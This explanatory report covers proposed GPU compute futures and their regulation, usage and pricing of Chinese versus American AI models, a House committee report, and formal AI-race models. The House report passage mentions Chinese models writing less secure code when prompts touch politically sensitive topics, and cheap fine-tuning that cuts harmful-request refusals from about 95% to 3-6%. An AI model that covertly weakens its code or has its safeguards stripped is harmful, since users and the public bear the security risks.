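A GPU rental index is an average of the hourly price of renting one type of chip. The publisher generally collects prices from cloud companies and trading venues, sorts them by chip, region and contract length, removes or adjusts those that are not comparable, and combines what remains into a single figure. Silicon Data does this daily for on-demand rates, the prices customers pay when they rent without a long commitment.

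According to the CFTC, some published price indexes rely wholly or partly on the rates that cloud companies post for their own services. The other raw prices come from actual transactions, but on venues that a small number of participants run or dominate.

CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) describes two futures contracts for computing power, one based on Nvidia's H100 GPU and one on its newer B200. Each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, which is one GPU running nonstop for an average month. Traders quote the price in dollars per GPU-hour, so a one-cent change is worth $7.30 per contract. CME would list a separate contract for each of the next 36 months.

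The contracts settle in cash, so nobody receives a GPU or time on one. If a buyer holds N contracts at an agreed price F, and the index gives a final price S, the buyer receives

730 × N × (S − F).

If S is lower than F, the result is negative and the buyer pays that amount to the seller.

In an example with made-up prices, a company will need 100 GPUs for 90 days, or 216,000 GPU-hours, which costs $540,000 at $2.50 an hour. The company worries that the price will rise before it rents the GPUs, so it buys 296 contracts at $2.50, spread over the three months, to cover almost exactly the hours it needs.

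| | Price falls to $1.75 | Price stays at $2.50 | Price rises to $3.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental bill | $378,000 | $540,000 | $702,000 |
| Futures gain or loss (rounded) | −$162,000 | 0 | +$162,000 |
| Net cost | $540,000 | $540,000 | $540,000 |

If the price rises to $3.25, the rental bill grows by $162,000 and the company gains the same amount on the futures. If the price falls equally far, the company loses on the futures what it saves on rent. At CME's planned fees for non-members, it would pay the exchange about $2,000 for the hedge, plus its broker's charges.

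In practice, the hedge would be less exact. The index might rise by 75 cents while the company's supplier raises its price by a dollar. The bill would then grow by $216,000, but the futures would repay only $162,000. Traders call this mismatch basis risk, and it is likely to be large for compute because prices differ so much between suppliers. Exchanges also collect losses on futures every day, so a startup might have to pay cash months before it gets the cheaper rent that offsets the loss.

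A hedge also does not secure any machines. If every GPU is taken, a company with a large futures profit still cannot train its model. Jasper Zhang, the head of the compute company Hyperbolic, describes the opposite problem in EconoTimes' *Hyperbolic CEO Proposes Market for Reselling Unused GPU Capacity* (2026), arguing that a company may hedge the price correctly and still have to pay for GPUs it reserved but no longer needs. Zhang wants a market for reselling such reservations. This would also do more than cash-settled futures to get compute to small users, as the Action Plan intends.

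### How far the comparison with oil holds

Like oil, compute is scarce, expensive and useful to many industries. The CFTC cites an estimate by the finance researcher Federico Bandi that the AI chips installed by the end of 2025 provide $430 billion to $1.3 trillion of computing a year, equal to 1.4% to 4% of the US economy. The range is wide because few actual prices are public. Even the low end would justify a futures market if size were all that mattered.

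The most important difference is that nobody can store compute. If a GPU sits idle on Tuesday, its owner cannot sell Tuesday's hours on Wednesday. This changes how futures prices behave. For oil, storage sets an approximate ceiling:

futures price ≤ today's price + interest + storage costs.

If the futures price of oil rises above today's price plus the cost of holding the oil until delivery, traders can buy oil now, store it and sell it for later delivery at a guaranteed profit. Their trades narrow the gap between the two prices. Compute can't be stored, so its price for next June depends entirely on what traders expect supply and demand to be then, and buyers have no stockpile to draw on in a shortage.

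Electricity has the same storage problem, so "digital electricity" would be a better name than "digital oil." The CFTC points to electricity as a precedent. Electricity futures have existed for decades, so a commodity does not have to be storable to have a futures market. Compute may even be easier to trade than electricity, because some AI work can wait a few hours and users can often send it to a data center in another region.

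Compute is also harder to grade than oil. Refiners can measure a crude's density and sulfur content, and the market has long experience of pricing those differences. How many hours on one chip equal an hour on another depends on the task, the memory, the network between the chips and how hot they get. Li and colleagues at KunlunMeta Research in Shanghai compared chip ratings based on manufacturers' data sheets with ratings of the same chips calibrated on measured performance. The two differed by 10.5% for Nvidia's H200, by about 31% for Huawei's Ascend 910B and by 74.2% for AMD's MI300X. KunlunMeta is promoting its own unit of compute and has an interest in showing that simpler ones fail, but differences this large would be a serious problem for any contract that treated chips as interchangeable.

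CME seems to have avoided the problem. According to Li and colleagues, CME's May announcement used a "standardized compute unit" equal to one hour on an H100, with fixed rates for converting other chips. The contracts it announced in August cover one named chip each. This makes them easier to price but splits trading between them, and a company that rents AMD or Google chips would have to hedge with an Nvidia contract and hope the prices move together.

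Stored oil is as useful in three years as it is today, but a GPU loses value whenever a better one comes out. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) puts the interval between chip generations at 18 to 24 months and concludes that a 12-month contract for a GPU might end with the delivery of an obsolete one. That is a good argument against trading the chips themselves, but a weaker one against trading their monthly rent. CME's most distant H100 contract would cover the rent of a chip that first shipped almost seven years earlier, and the chip's owner would be glad to fix that rent in advance, largely because the chip is losing value. Finding someone to take the other side of the trade would be harder, since few AI developers know which old chips they will want in 2029.

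The last difference is the number of sellers. *AI Token Futures Market* likens Nvidia to OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, because Nvidia has more than 80% of the market for high-end AI chips and can largely set their price. It also reports that the price of an H100 rose from about $25,000 to over $40,000 during the 2023 shortage. But the supply of these chips is more concentrated than the supply of oil, because OPEC's members together produce well under half of the world's oil. Nvidia does not directly control rental prices, since cloud companies own most of the GPUs that customers rent. The rental market is also concentrated, because a handful of American companies own most of the world's AI compute.

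### Can anyone trust the price?

An exchange may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". For a cash-settled contract, this mostly depends on the index. Under the CFTC's guidance, the settlement price must be reliable, public and timely, and must come from a market with enough trading to resist manipulation.

Posted rates are an obvious weakness. Suppose an index is a simple average of ten cloud companies' posted prices, and one of those companies holds 10,000 contracts that gain when the index rises. If it raises its posted price by 50 cents on the last day, the index rises by five cents and its contracts gain $365,000. It might lose a few on-demand customers that day, but most of its income could come from private contracts at already agreed prices. Silicon Data may weight or filter prices in a way that would prevent this, but the CFTC asks what would stop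 a provider from changing a posted rate, moving its capacity on or off a venue, or refusing to trade while the index publisher collects prices.

It also asks whether a contract should be allowed to settle on data that the CFTC may be unable to see or check. This may be the hardest question in the document, because outsiders could not verify an index that includes private deals, but one that uses only public prices might miss most of the money in the market.

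Members of the CFTC's Innovation Advisory Committee raised similar doubts at their meeting on August 20. According to FIA, participants described growing demand among AI developers and data center operators for hedges, but several questioned whether the underlying market was standardized, liquid and transparent enough. Some wanted safe harbors or exemptions so that exchanges could test products while the market developed. Don Wilson, founder of the trading firm DRW, thought this was unnecessary because the existing process could handle compute if exchanges showed that their prices were sound. Wilson has an interest in the outcome because DRW backs Silicon Data.

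Lai (2026), in *Ornn AI calls for existing CFTC framework to regulate compute derivatives*, reports that ICE's partner, Ornn, similarly told the CFTC that existing law, applied flexibly, already protects against manipulation and distorted settlement prices. Wilson and Ornn are probably right that the CFTC does not need new law, because the ban on easily manipulated contracts already covers the problem. But it is unclear whether any current index would pass that test.

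CME's public complaint was about fairness. Bautzer (2026), in *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*, reported that Duffy had questioned the long review of CME's contracts when Kalshi, a prediction market, already offered a similar product. That does look inconsistent, but the CFTC could also resolve the inconsistency by examining Kalshi's product more closely. Duffy himself had warned the committee that event contracts vulnerable to manipulation could damage confidence in the whole industry.

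The best argument for going ahead is that trading could improve the prices. In May, Carmen Li, chief executive of Silicon Data, described the compute market as highly fragmented, with prices that "can vary dramatically across providers, regions and contract structures". Li saw this as the reason a benchmark was needed, but the CFTC repeated her description almost word for word in August as a reason for caution. Dina (2026) wrote in *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October* that the futures would give AI compute a public reference price for the first time. Customers could use that price to bargain, and sellers may find it harder to charge two customers very different rates for the same thing. But if posted rates start to decide who gains millions on futures, cloud companies will have a new reason to distort them or stop publishing them.

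In October, the Hyperliquid Policy Center, an advocacy group connected with the crypto trading platform Hyperliquid, proposed more detailed safeguards to the CFTC. These included limits on positions and borrowing, market surveillance and public index methods, according to EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures* (2026). The group also proposed letting exchanges use several indexes as long as each was reliable. Position limits would help most in the invented example above, because the company gains from moving the index only if it holds a great many contracts.

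The center also wants perpetual contracts, which never expire. These are Hyperliquid's specialty, and Trump said on August 19 that Selig was working to bring the platform into the United States legally. With a perpetual contract, a company doesn't have to replace its hedge every month. But the contract has no final settlement date, so it relies on regular "funding" payments between buyers and sellers to keep its price near the index, and these make the cost of the hedge hard to predict. An ordinary future is a better fit for a company that knows it needs GPUs for 90 days.

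### The missed launch

CME Group (2026) announced on August 11 that trading would begin on October 5, pending regulatory review. When Chmiel wrote on August 20, the CFTC's consultation did not in itself delay the contracts, but The Information's *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* later reported that CME would not have approval in time for its launch. The CFTC extended its review by 45 days, to November 9, citing "novel or complex issues" and the consultation. CME withdrew its starting date without setting another.

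In late October, Duffy still hoped for approval "sooner rather than later" (Basar, 2026, *CME on Track for Record Year*). By then the consultation had closed with more than 100 responses (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*).

The CFTC appears to have announced no decision on November 9. Under its rules, a contract that an exchange submits for approval normally counts as approved when the review period ends, unless the CFTC objects or the exchange agrees to wait longer. CME does not seem to have started trading, so a reasonable guess is that it agreed to wait. On November 18, Nodal and Architect were still seeking approval for their own contracts (Srinivasan, 2026, *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures*).

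Investors still seem interested. Compute Desk will spend the $45 million it raised that month on price indexes, trading tools and technology for physical delivery. A contract with physical delivery would give the buyer actual GPU time, so it would protect against shortages as well as high prices, and it would depend less on an index. But the seller would have to deliver hours of an agreed quality, and the exchange would have to define that quality.

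### Would a futures market help the US win?

The strongest case for Selig's claim is about borrowing. Data center operators borrow to buy GPUs and repay the debt from rent. Lenders charge them more because they may be unable to pay if rents fall. AI developers face the opposite risk, that rents will rise. Both could reduce their risk by trading with each other through a futures exchange.

In another invented case, an operator rents out 10,000 GPUs all year at $2.50 an hour and earns $219 million. Its loan payments and running costs come to $170 million. If the rent drops to $1.50, its income falls to about $131 million and it cannot pay its bills. If it had sold futures at $2.50 for half its capacity, it would gain nearly $44 million on them, bringing its total income to about $175 million, just enough to pay those bills. A bank should be willing to lend to the hedged operator at a lower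 rate. Each percentage point off the interest rate saves $10 million a year for every $1 billion borrowed, and some of that money could buy more GPUs.

This benefit is real but probably limited. The operator would need to sell 5,000 contracts for every month of the year, which could be difficult in a new market without pushing the price down. CME's contracts stop after three years, while a data center building may last for decades. A long private lease at a fixed price also protects both sides, and the largest AI developers and cloud companies already use such leases. Smaller operators and their customers would benefit most, which was the Action Plan's aim, but the contracts are unlikely to do much for the few companies that build frontier models.

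"Cannot win" is much too strong. The United States gained its large lead in compute before any of these exchanges listed compute futures. The main bottlenecks in the two countries are advanced memory, chipmaking machines and electricity, and a futures contract supplies none of them. At best, investors can infer from a high futures price that building more would be profitable.

The history of oil also counts against Selig's claim. New York has had a leading crude oil futures market since 1983, but American dependence on imported oil kept growing for more than 20 years afterward. Brent, the other major oil benchmark, is named after a British field in the North Sea and remained a world standard while British production collapsed. Hosting a benchmark brings fees, jobs and some influence over contract terms, but it did not give either country control of the oil.

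Chinese companies that rent GPUs abroad could also use a public price when they negotiate, and some might be able to hedge with the contracts. China is also developing its own measures of computing power. Li and colleagues describe a unit from the Chinese company DataCanvas called "one degree of compute", which is already used for billing. It equals one hour of work at 312 trillion operations a second, the rated speed of Nvidia's A100. Nvidia now needs a US license to sell that chip to China.

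If compute futures start trading, their prices will be weak evidence for or against Trump's claim that the United States is "way ahead". High H100 rents could mean that American AI companies are thriving or that they cannot get enough electricity, while low rents could mean that demand has collapsed or that customers have switched to better chips. Comparing rents for the same chip in the United States and China would be more useful, since a large and lasting premium in China would suggest that export controls were keeping GPUs scarce there. CME's two contracts would not show that premium because each would settle on a single index for its chip.

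## Who uses Chinese and American models

In 2026 Chinese models led American ones in downloads and in traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to models from many companies. That lead is mostly in uses where models are free or very cheap, and American companies earned far more from AI. So far the wider use of Chinese models has brought their developers little income and has not clearly narrowed the gap with the best American models.

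### Downloads

Most download figures come from Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing open-weight models. Hugging Face (2026) reported in March that Chinese models had accounted for 41% of downloads over the past year, more than any other country's. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracks about 1,500 of the main open language models, shows that Chinese models overtook American ones in downloads in the summer of 2025.

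Download counts leave out ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which can't be downloaded. They are also a poor measure of how much a model is used. A company can download a model once and serve a million customers with it, while an automated testing system may fetch the same small model thousands of times. Hugging Face acknowledges that such systems inflate the figures for small models. Among models of known size, those with under 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads to date and those with over 100 billion account for 1%, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026). Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is in the larger size group. China's share of downloads is therefore weak evidence about its frontier models.

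The largest download figure comes from Alibaba, which said in August that people had downloaded its Qwen models more than 3 billion times in six months. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, set this against 418 million downloads for Google and 227 million for Meta in 2026. These figures are hard to compare because the first came from Alibaba and the other two from Hugging Face. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of Hugging Face's download history from June 2020 to August 2025, covered 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models. Either downloads have risen sharply since then or Alibaba is counting something different.

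Derivatives, the modified versions that other people publish, are better evidence of use because making one takes work. Constellation Research (2026) quotes Hugging Face as counting 151,448 derivatives of Qwen by summer, 2.6 times as many as for all of Meta's models. Alibaba claims more than 300,000. Even by the lower count, Qwen is the most popular base for other developers' work.

A capable Chinese model does not always attract many users, though. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a month after its release, had less than 5% as many downloads as OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss had at the same age. American companies can compete for users of open-weight models when they release a suitable one.

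### Traffic and spending

OpenRouter counts tokens, so it measures use more directly than downloads do. Its figures, in trillions of tokens a week, come from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) and Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026):

| Week in 2026 | All models | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|---|
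| September 7–13 | 127 | 61.2 | 21.8 |
| November 16–22 | 210 | 111.2 | 19.2 |

The November split covers only the nine most popular models, six of them Chinese. The other 80 trillion tokens went to models further down the list. Even if all of those models were American, China would still lead, because its six models alone handled 53% of the traffic. A year earlier, OpenRouter's weekly total was 7.18 trillion tokens, and the top nine included only one Chinese model.

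The Chinese lead depends heavily on one model. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash 1017 processed about 65 trillion tokens that week, nearly 60% of the Chinese total and more than three times as many as the three American models combined.

OpenRouter's data miss most of the market. Yicai Global points out that they exclude developers' own paid services, cloud platforms, consumer apps and models that companies run on their own machines. A bank that buys Claude through its cloud provider, for example, would not appear in the figures. OpenRouter also lets developers compare prices and switch models easily, so its users probably care more about price than most customers do.

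A token count also gives cheap and valuable work the same weight. Spending on OpenRouter shows a different pattern, according to *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026), an article on a Chinese state-run website. Writing software was the largest category, with 16.2% of total spending. Within that category, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 took 22% of spending and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1%. This is a good result for Moonshot, but far from the six-to-one Chinese lead in tokens.

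### Chatbot users, revenue and businesses

Figures for consumers are older and harder to compare. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT in October 2025. China's official internet research center counted 515 million users of generative AI in the country in June 2025, across all services. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, and the government blocks many foreign websites, so the popularity of Chinese chatbots there does not show that people would choose them over American ones.

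The gap in revenue is much wider. OpenAI's annualized revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, while Z.ai reported about 312 million yuan ($43 million) for 2024. Even if Z.ai's revenue had since grown twentyfold, it would be less than a twentieth of OpenAI's 2025 figure. But Z.ai is only one company, and Alibaba's and ByteDance's AI revenue is hard to separate from their other revenue.

There is no good count of how many businesses use Chinese models and how many use American ones. The US Census Bureau asks companies whether they use AI, but not whose models they use. DW reported that companies, government services and makers of consumer devices in China now widely use domestic models, but it gave no percentage. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) includes a survey of more than 1,400 developers around the world, of whom 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones and half used both.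 Open models reached production, meaning real use by customers or staff, 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. The survey counts developers rather than companies or spending, and "open" includes American and European models as well as Chinese ones.

### Why people choose Chinese models

Price is the most common explanation. Technology specialist Alvin Graylin told DW that for 98% of customers, a difference of 1 to 2% in knowledge "isn't worth paying 10 to 20 times more". The 98% is presumably a guess, but about 60% of companies were limiting their AI spending in some way in June, according to research by the bank UBS cited in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* (龙, 2026). Many companies now use "model routing", which sends difficult work to an expensive model and simple work to a cheap one. This gives Chinese developers an opportunity, and it means a company can use far more Chinese tokens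 than American ones while still relying on an American model for its most important work.

Open weights also give users control, since a developer cannot withdraw a model that users have already downloaded. The US government's brief ban on overseas access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in the summer of 2026 reminded foreign customers of this advantage.

The models are also good enough for many tasks. GLM-5.2 beat Fable 5 in a test of designing a web page from a single request, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). Only 17% of the developers in Mozilla's survey named inadequate performance as a challenge with open models, while 27% named the cost of computing. But some weaknesses would matter a great deal to certain customers. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 41% on a test of finding several facts scattered through a very long text, compared with 89% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

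### What a finished task costs

List prices make the Chinese advantage look enormous. The table uses the GLM-5.2 and Fable 5 prices that 凤凰网 reported in December and the prices of two other Anthropic models from 龙. It covers only output tokens, the text that a model writes:

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Cost of 20,000 tokens | Tokens from GLM-5.2 for the same money |
|---|---|---|---|
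| GLM-5.2 | $4.40 | $0.09 | 20,000 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $5 | $0.10 | 23,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $25 | $0.50 | 114,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $50 | $1.00 | 227,000 |

GLM-5.2 could use 11 times as many tokens as Fable 5 on a task before it cost more. Opus 4.6 may be a fairer comparison, since it matched GLM-5.2 in the British and American cybersecurity tests. GLM-5.2 could use nearly six times as many tokens as Opus 4.6 before it cost more. American companies do sell cheap models, such as Haiku 4.5, which costs almost the same as GLM-5.2, but they mostly lack a cheap model that is as capable as GLM-5.2.

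Users ultimately pay for finished work, including failed attempts and the time people spend checking the results. If they keep trying until an attempt succeeds, the average cost is

(price per token × tokens per attempt + cost of checking) / share of attempts that succeed.

Suppose that Fable 5 uses 20,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time, while GLM-5.2 uses 60,000 and succeeds 60% of the time. These figures are invented. If software can check the answer for free, a finished task costs $1.25 with Fable 5 and $0.44 with GLM-5.2. If an engineer paid $60 an hour spends ten minutes checking each attempt, a finished task costs $13.75 with Fable 5 and $17.11 with GLM-5.2. With these numbers, Fable 5 is cheaper when checking takes more than about two minutes.

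This probably explains much of the difference between traffic and spending on OpenRouter. Cheap models suit work that software can check, or that nobody needs to check carefully. For work that takes up an expert's time, the price of tokens hardly matters.

The saving also depends heavily on which American model a company would otherwise use, as the cost comparisons by CAISI and UK AISI showed. The lowest prices may not last. DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level on August 16, and Mozilla put the price of the best open model in September at 60% of that of the leading closed model.

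### The House chairmen's report

On November 20, 2026, two Republican committee chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. They also asked whether American companies had to choose between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). They concluded that the United States has no open-weight model that competes on both price and performance. The best American open-weight model ranked tenth in the latest comparison they reviewed, behind six Chinese models.

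US lawmakers who warned of dependence on Chinese AI cited Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the programming tool Cursor, as examples. Airbnb runs modified Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere built its main model, Composer 2, on a model from Moonshot. This became public only when an independent developer recognized the Moonshot model.

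Airbnb and DoorDash said they had paid Chinese developers nothing, so their use of Chinese models would not show up in the developers' revenue. If the companies run the models on their own servers, it would not show up in OpenRouter's traffic either.

The chairmen compared the models to equipment from the Chinese telecom companies Huawei and ZTE, which spread through American networks because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later created a $5 billion program to remove it. The comparison is fairly weak because companies can replace software far more easily than equipment on thousands of cell towers. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. The chairmen have a better point about tracing, since a modified and renamed model, such as Composer 2, is harder to find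 than a Huawei antenna.

The committees also warned that some Chinese models write less secure code when a prompt mentions politically sensitive topics. Independent researchers found this, as Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes. The committees accepted that running a model in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. The model itself may still behave badly, and a company can reduce that risk by testing it but cannot rule it out.

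In September an American AI developer reported that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier, according to the report on the House Homeland Security Committee's website. If so, a Chinese model matched the jump in cyber ability that American models made in April. The chairmen wrote that it was no longer safe to assume that Chinese models were six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity. But the lag in their own example is five months, which is within UK AISI's estimate of four to seven. The model is dangerous because anyone, including hackers, can download it. According to the chairmen, someone could reduce its refusals of harmful requests from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400.

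This is a serious argument about releasing such models, but it has little to do with Airbnb's customer service, because a hacker can download the model whether or not American companies use it. The chairmen's proposals mostly address the companies' use. These would bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with narrow exceptions, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. The chairmen also propose an "AI bill of materials" that would list a product's models for buyers, systematic testing of Chinese models, and a national effort to build American open-weight ones. The national effort looks the most likely to change what companies choose, because it would give them an alternative with the same advantages.

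Smalley (2026) wrote in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that none of the three companies immediately responded to a request for comment. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research group, welcomed the report for identifying the risks of leaving the cheap open-model market to China.

Advocates of open models had already drawn a different conclusion from the same facts. In August, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, complained that American labs were "building in silos" (Stan, *Hugging Face CEO*, 2026). After American models broke into Hugging Face, the company used a Chinese model to investigate. Delangue has also argued that technology companies should not hand their core abilities to a closed service they cannot control. Hugging Face benefits when companies use open models, but its argument and the chairmen's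 both support more American open-weight releases. In China, experts quoted in Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) called the inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers.

### Partnerships and exports

Both governments are also trying to spread their countries' AI abroad. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the developing world, Asia Times (2026) reported. Chinese state media and commentators claimed that the partnerships had frightened Washington into seeking talks on AI. This is unlikely to be the main reason for the talks, since Trump and Xi had already discussed AI in May. The partners are governments, so their number doesn't measure how many people or companies use Chinese models. Alibaba's sales of Qwen through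 its cloud service in Southeast Asia and Africa, which Rai mentions, may bring in more users.

The US government is responding with the American AI Exports Program, which Trump ordered in July 2025. The program invites groups of companies to offer foreign buyers a complete package of chips, data systems, models, security and applications, and the government can support selected packages with loans and loan guarantees. China would struggle to offer comparable chips while it is short of them at home. But a country can buy American hardware and still run free Chinese models on it. The brief ban on Fable 5 will also have made some governments wonder whether they can rely on access to American models.

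### Income, influence and feedback

Wide use would help China catch up if it earned developers money for chips and research, but so far it has earned them little. A free download brings in nothing, and when another company hosts the model, that company may keep the customer's payment. American models also need fewer sales to earn the same amount. On the November figures, the three American models in OpenRouter's top nine would bring in more than the six Chinese ones if they cost, on average, more than six times as much per token. Chinese developers are now trying to earn more. Besides DeepSeek's price increase, the chairmen noted new licenses that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. But higher prices would weaken the main reason for choosing these models.

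Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, expects the companies that install AI in factories and retrain workers to make more money than the companies that build models. He sees China's many factories as its greatest advantage. If he is right, China could gain a great deal economically without matching the best American models, though the money would not necessarily reach the Chinese developers trying to match them.

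华尔街见闻 reported that most of the American open-weight models with over 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were adapted from Chinese ones. Developers who learn the tools that fit Qwen may use it again, but their loyalty looks weak. Hugging Face found that activity around an open model lasts about six weeks on average, and that developers who stop updating their models lose users quickly. China's influence will last only as long as its developers keep releasing competitive models.

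*Two Loops* (Luong 2026) makes the best case that use improves the models themselves. As more people adopt an open model, they find faults, make it run faster and publish better versions, which attracts more users. Developers can build these improvements into their next model at almost no cost, which helps when they are short of compute. But when Airbnb runs Qwen on its own servers, Alibaba does not automatically see the 80,000 daily exchanges. OpenAI and Anthropic can see how people use their services and train on some conversations where their terms allow it. American developers can also study published improvements to Qwen.

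If this feedback were strong enough to close the gap quickly, some effect should be visible by now, because Chinese models have led in downloads since the summer of 2025. On Epoch AI's index, the Chinese lag has barely changed since then, though UK AISI found that open models had gained two or three months in cybersecurity. User feedback may have contributed to that gain, but so may better training methods, smuggled chips or copying from American models.

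## What a lead is worth and how fast rivals can copy it

Trump has argued that regulation could cause the United States to lose its lead in AI. In the best-known formal model of an AI race, this happens only if the rules are too strict for the size of the lead, so a country with a bigger lead can adopt stricter rules without losing it. The model treats the lead as fixed, but in practice Chinese developers have learned from American AI models, although how much this has helped them is disputed.

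### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

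A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is hostility. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, while at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of almost s − Δ. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s and the follower gets (1 − e)s. The follower gains nothing by overtaking as long as

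s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is more than 1. With hostility at 0.5, the formula gives:

| Lead (Δ) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Follower's payoff, whether it overtakes or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 20% | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 0.5 |

Lower hostility has a similar effect to a longer lead. If hostility (e) fell to 0.25, a lead of 0.1 would allow a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.2.

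### What a rule would cost the leader

A law could require a safety level of up to Δ/e without making the leader lose the race. The law would be pointless only if the leading country were a single team, which would choose that level anyway. The United States has several frontier developers, and on Epoch AI's index the leading ones were much closer to each other in August than to their Chinese rivals.

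Without a common rule, these companies race each other, and the small gap between the top two limits how cautious they can be. A rule that bound all of them equally would let them use the larger gap with China to be more cautious. In this model, then, a secure national lead is a reason to adopt a common rule.

Trump is right that a strict enough safety rule would make the leader lose the race. If the law required complete safety from a leader with a lead of 0.4, the follower would win with a safety level just below 0.6, and the leader's expected payoff would fall from 0.8 to 0.3.

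With a lead of only 0.1, the follower can win under the same law with a safety level of almost 0.9. The leader loses the race, but its expected payoff still rises from 0.2 to 0.45, because the chance of disaster drops from 80% to about 10%. Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss this case, though it follows from their payoffs. The leader gains only if the follower is as careful as it can be while still winning, and only if hostility is below about 0.87. An official who thinks a Chinese victory would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe would still prefer to race.

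### What newer models change

The model has some weak assumptions. Teams choose their safety level once, so they can't respond to a rival's restraint. Capability never changes, so they can't catch up by copying. There is only one prize, and the model gives no way to convert a six-month lag into a value of Δ.

The first of these assumptions probably explains the paper's oddest result, that teams are safest when nobody knows how capable any team is. With two teams, hostility of 0.5 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formulas give a 42% chance of disaster if everyone knows all the capabilities and no chance if nobody knows any of them. On this view, publishing estimates of the gap between countries is dangerous.

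Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, come close to the opposite conclusion because the two firms in their model can watch each other stop. If each sees at once when the other stops, competition pushes the technology only up to a definite limit. Both may race until disaster is certain if they learn of a stop too slowly, or if each has too little trust that the other is rational enough to stop. Transparency can also backfire at middling levels of trust, since a firm that can quickly detect a rival's stop is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first.

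In a second model, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let firms speed up, slow down or pause whenever they like, while safety research advances at a fixed speed. Disaster is possible only when the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety research. Two firms that start level at that boundary do better by keeping pace with safety than by racing forever if

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

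Here λ is roughly the rate of disaster if both firms race, g is the speed of safety research as a share of the firms' top speed, and α − β is the rate at which profits grow when both race. If profits grow 20% a year when both race and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, pacing is better once the risk of disaster exceeds about 10% a year.

When the risk, λ, is low enough, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind Fudenberg and Koh mainly study, and when it is high enough, pacing is the only one. In the pacing equilibrium, the leader gets a certain distance ahead of safety research and then deliberately gives up part of its lead by pausing until either that research or its rival catches up. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. If so, the dispute over rules is largely about the size of λ. Trump has called fears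 that AI will destroy humanity a hoax, which amounts to assuming that λ is near zero, and racing makes sense under that assumption.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three labs, from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that beats human scientists in every field. In the model, racing labs get there in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on the share of compute they spend on research would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the chance to 4.1%. The model's inputs are judgments rather than measurements, and most come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also set the strength of competition so that the labs would race at the assumed speed, which weakens his finding that competition explains most of the racing.

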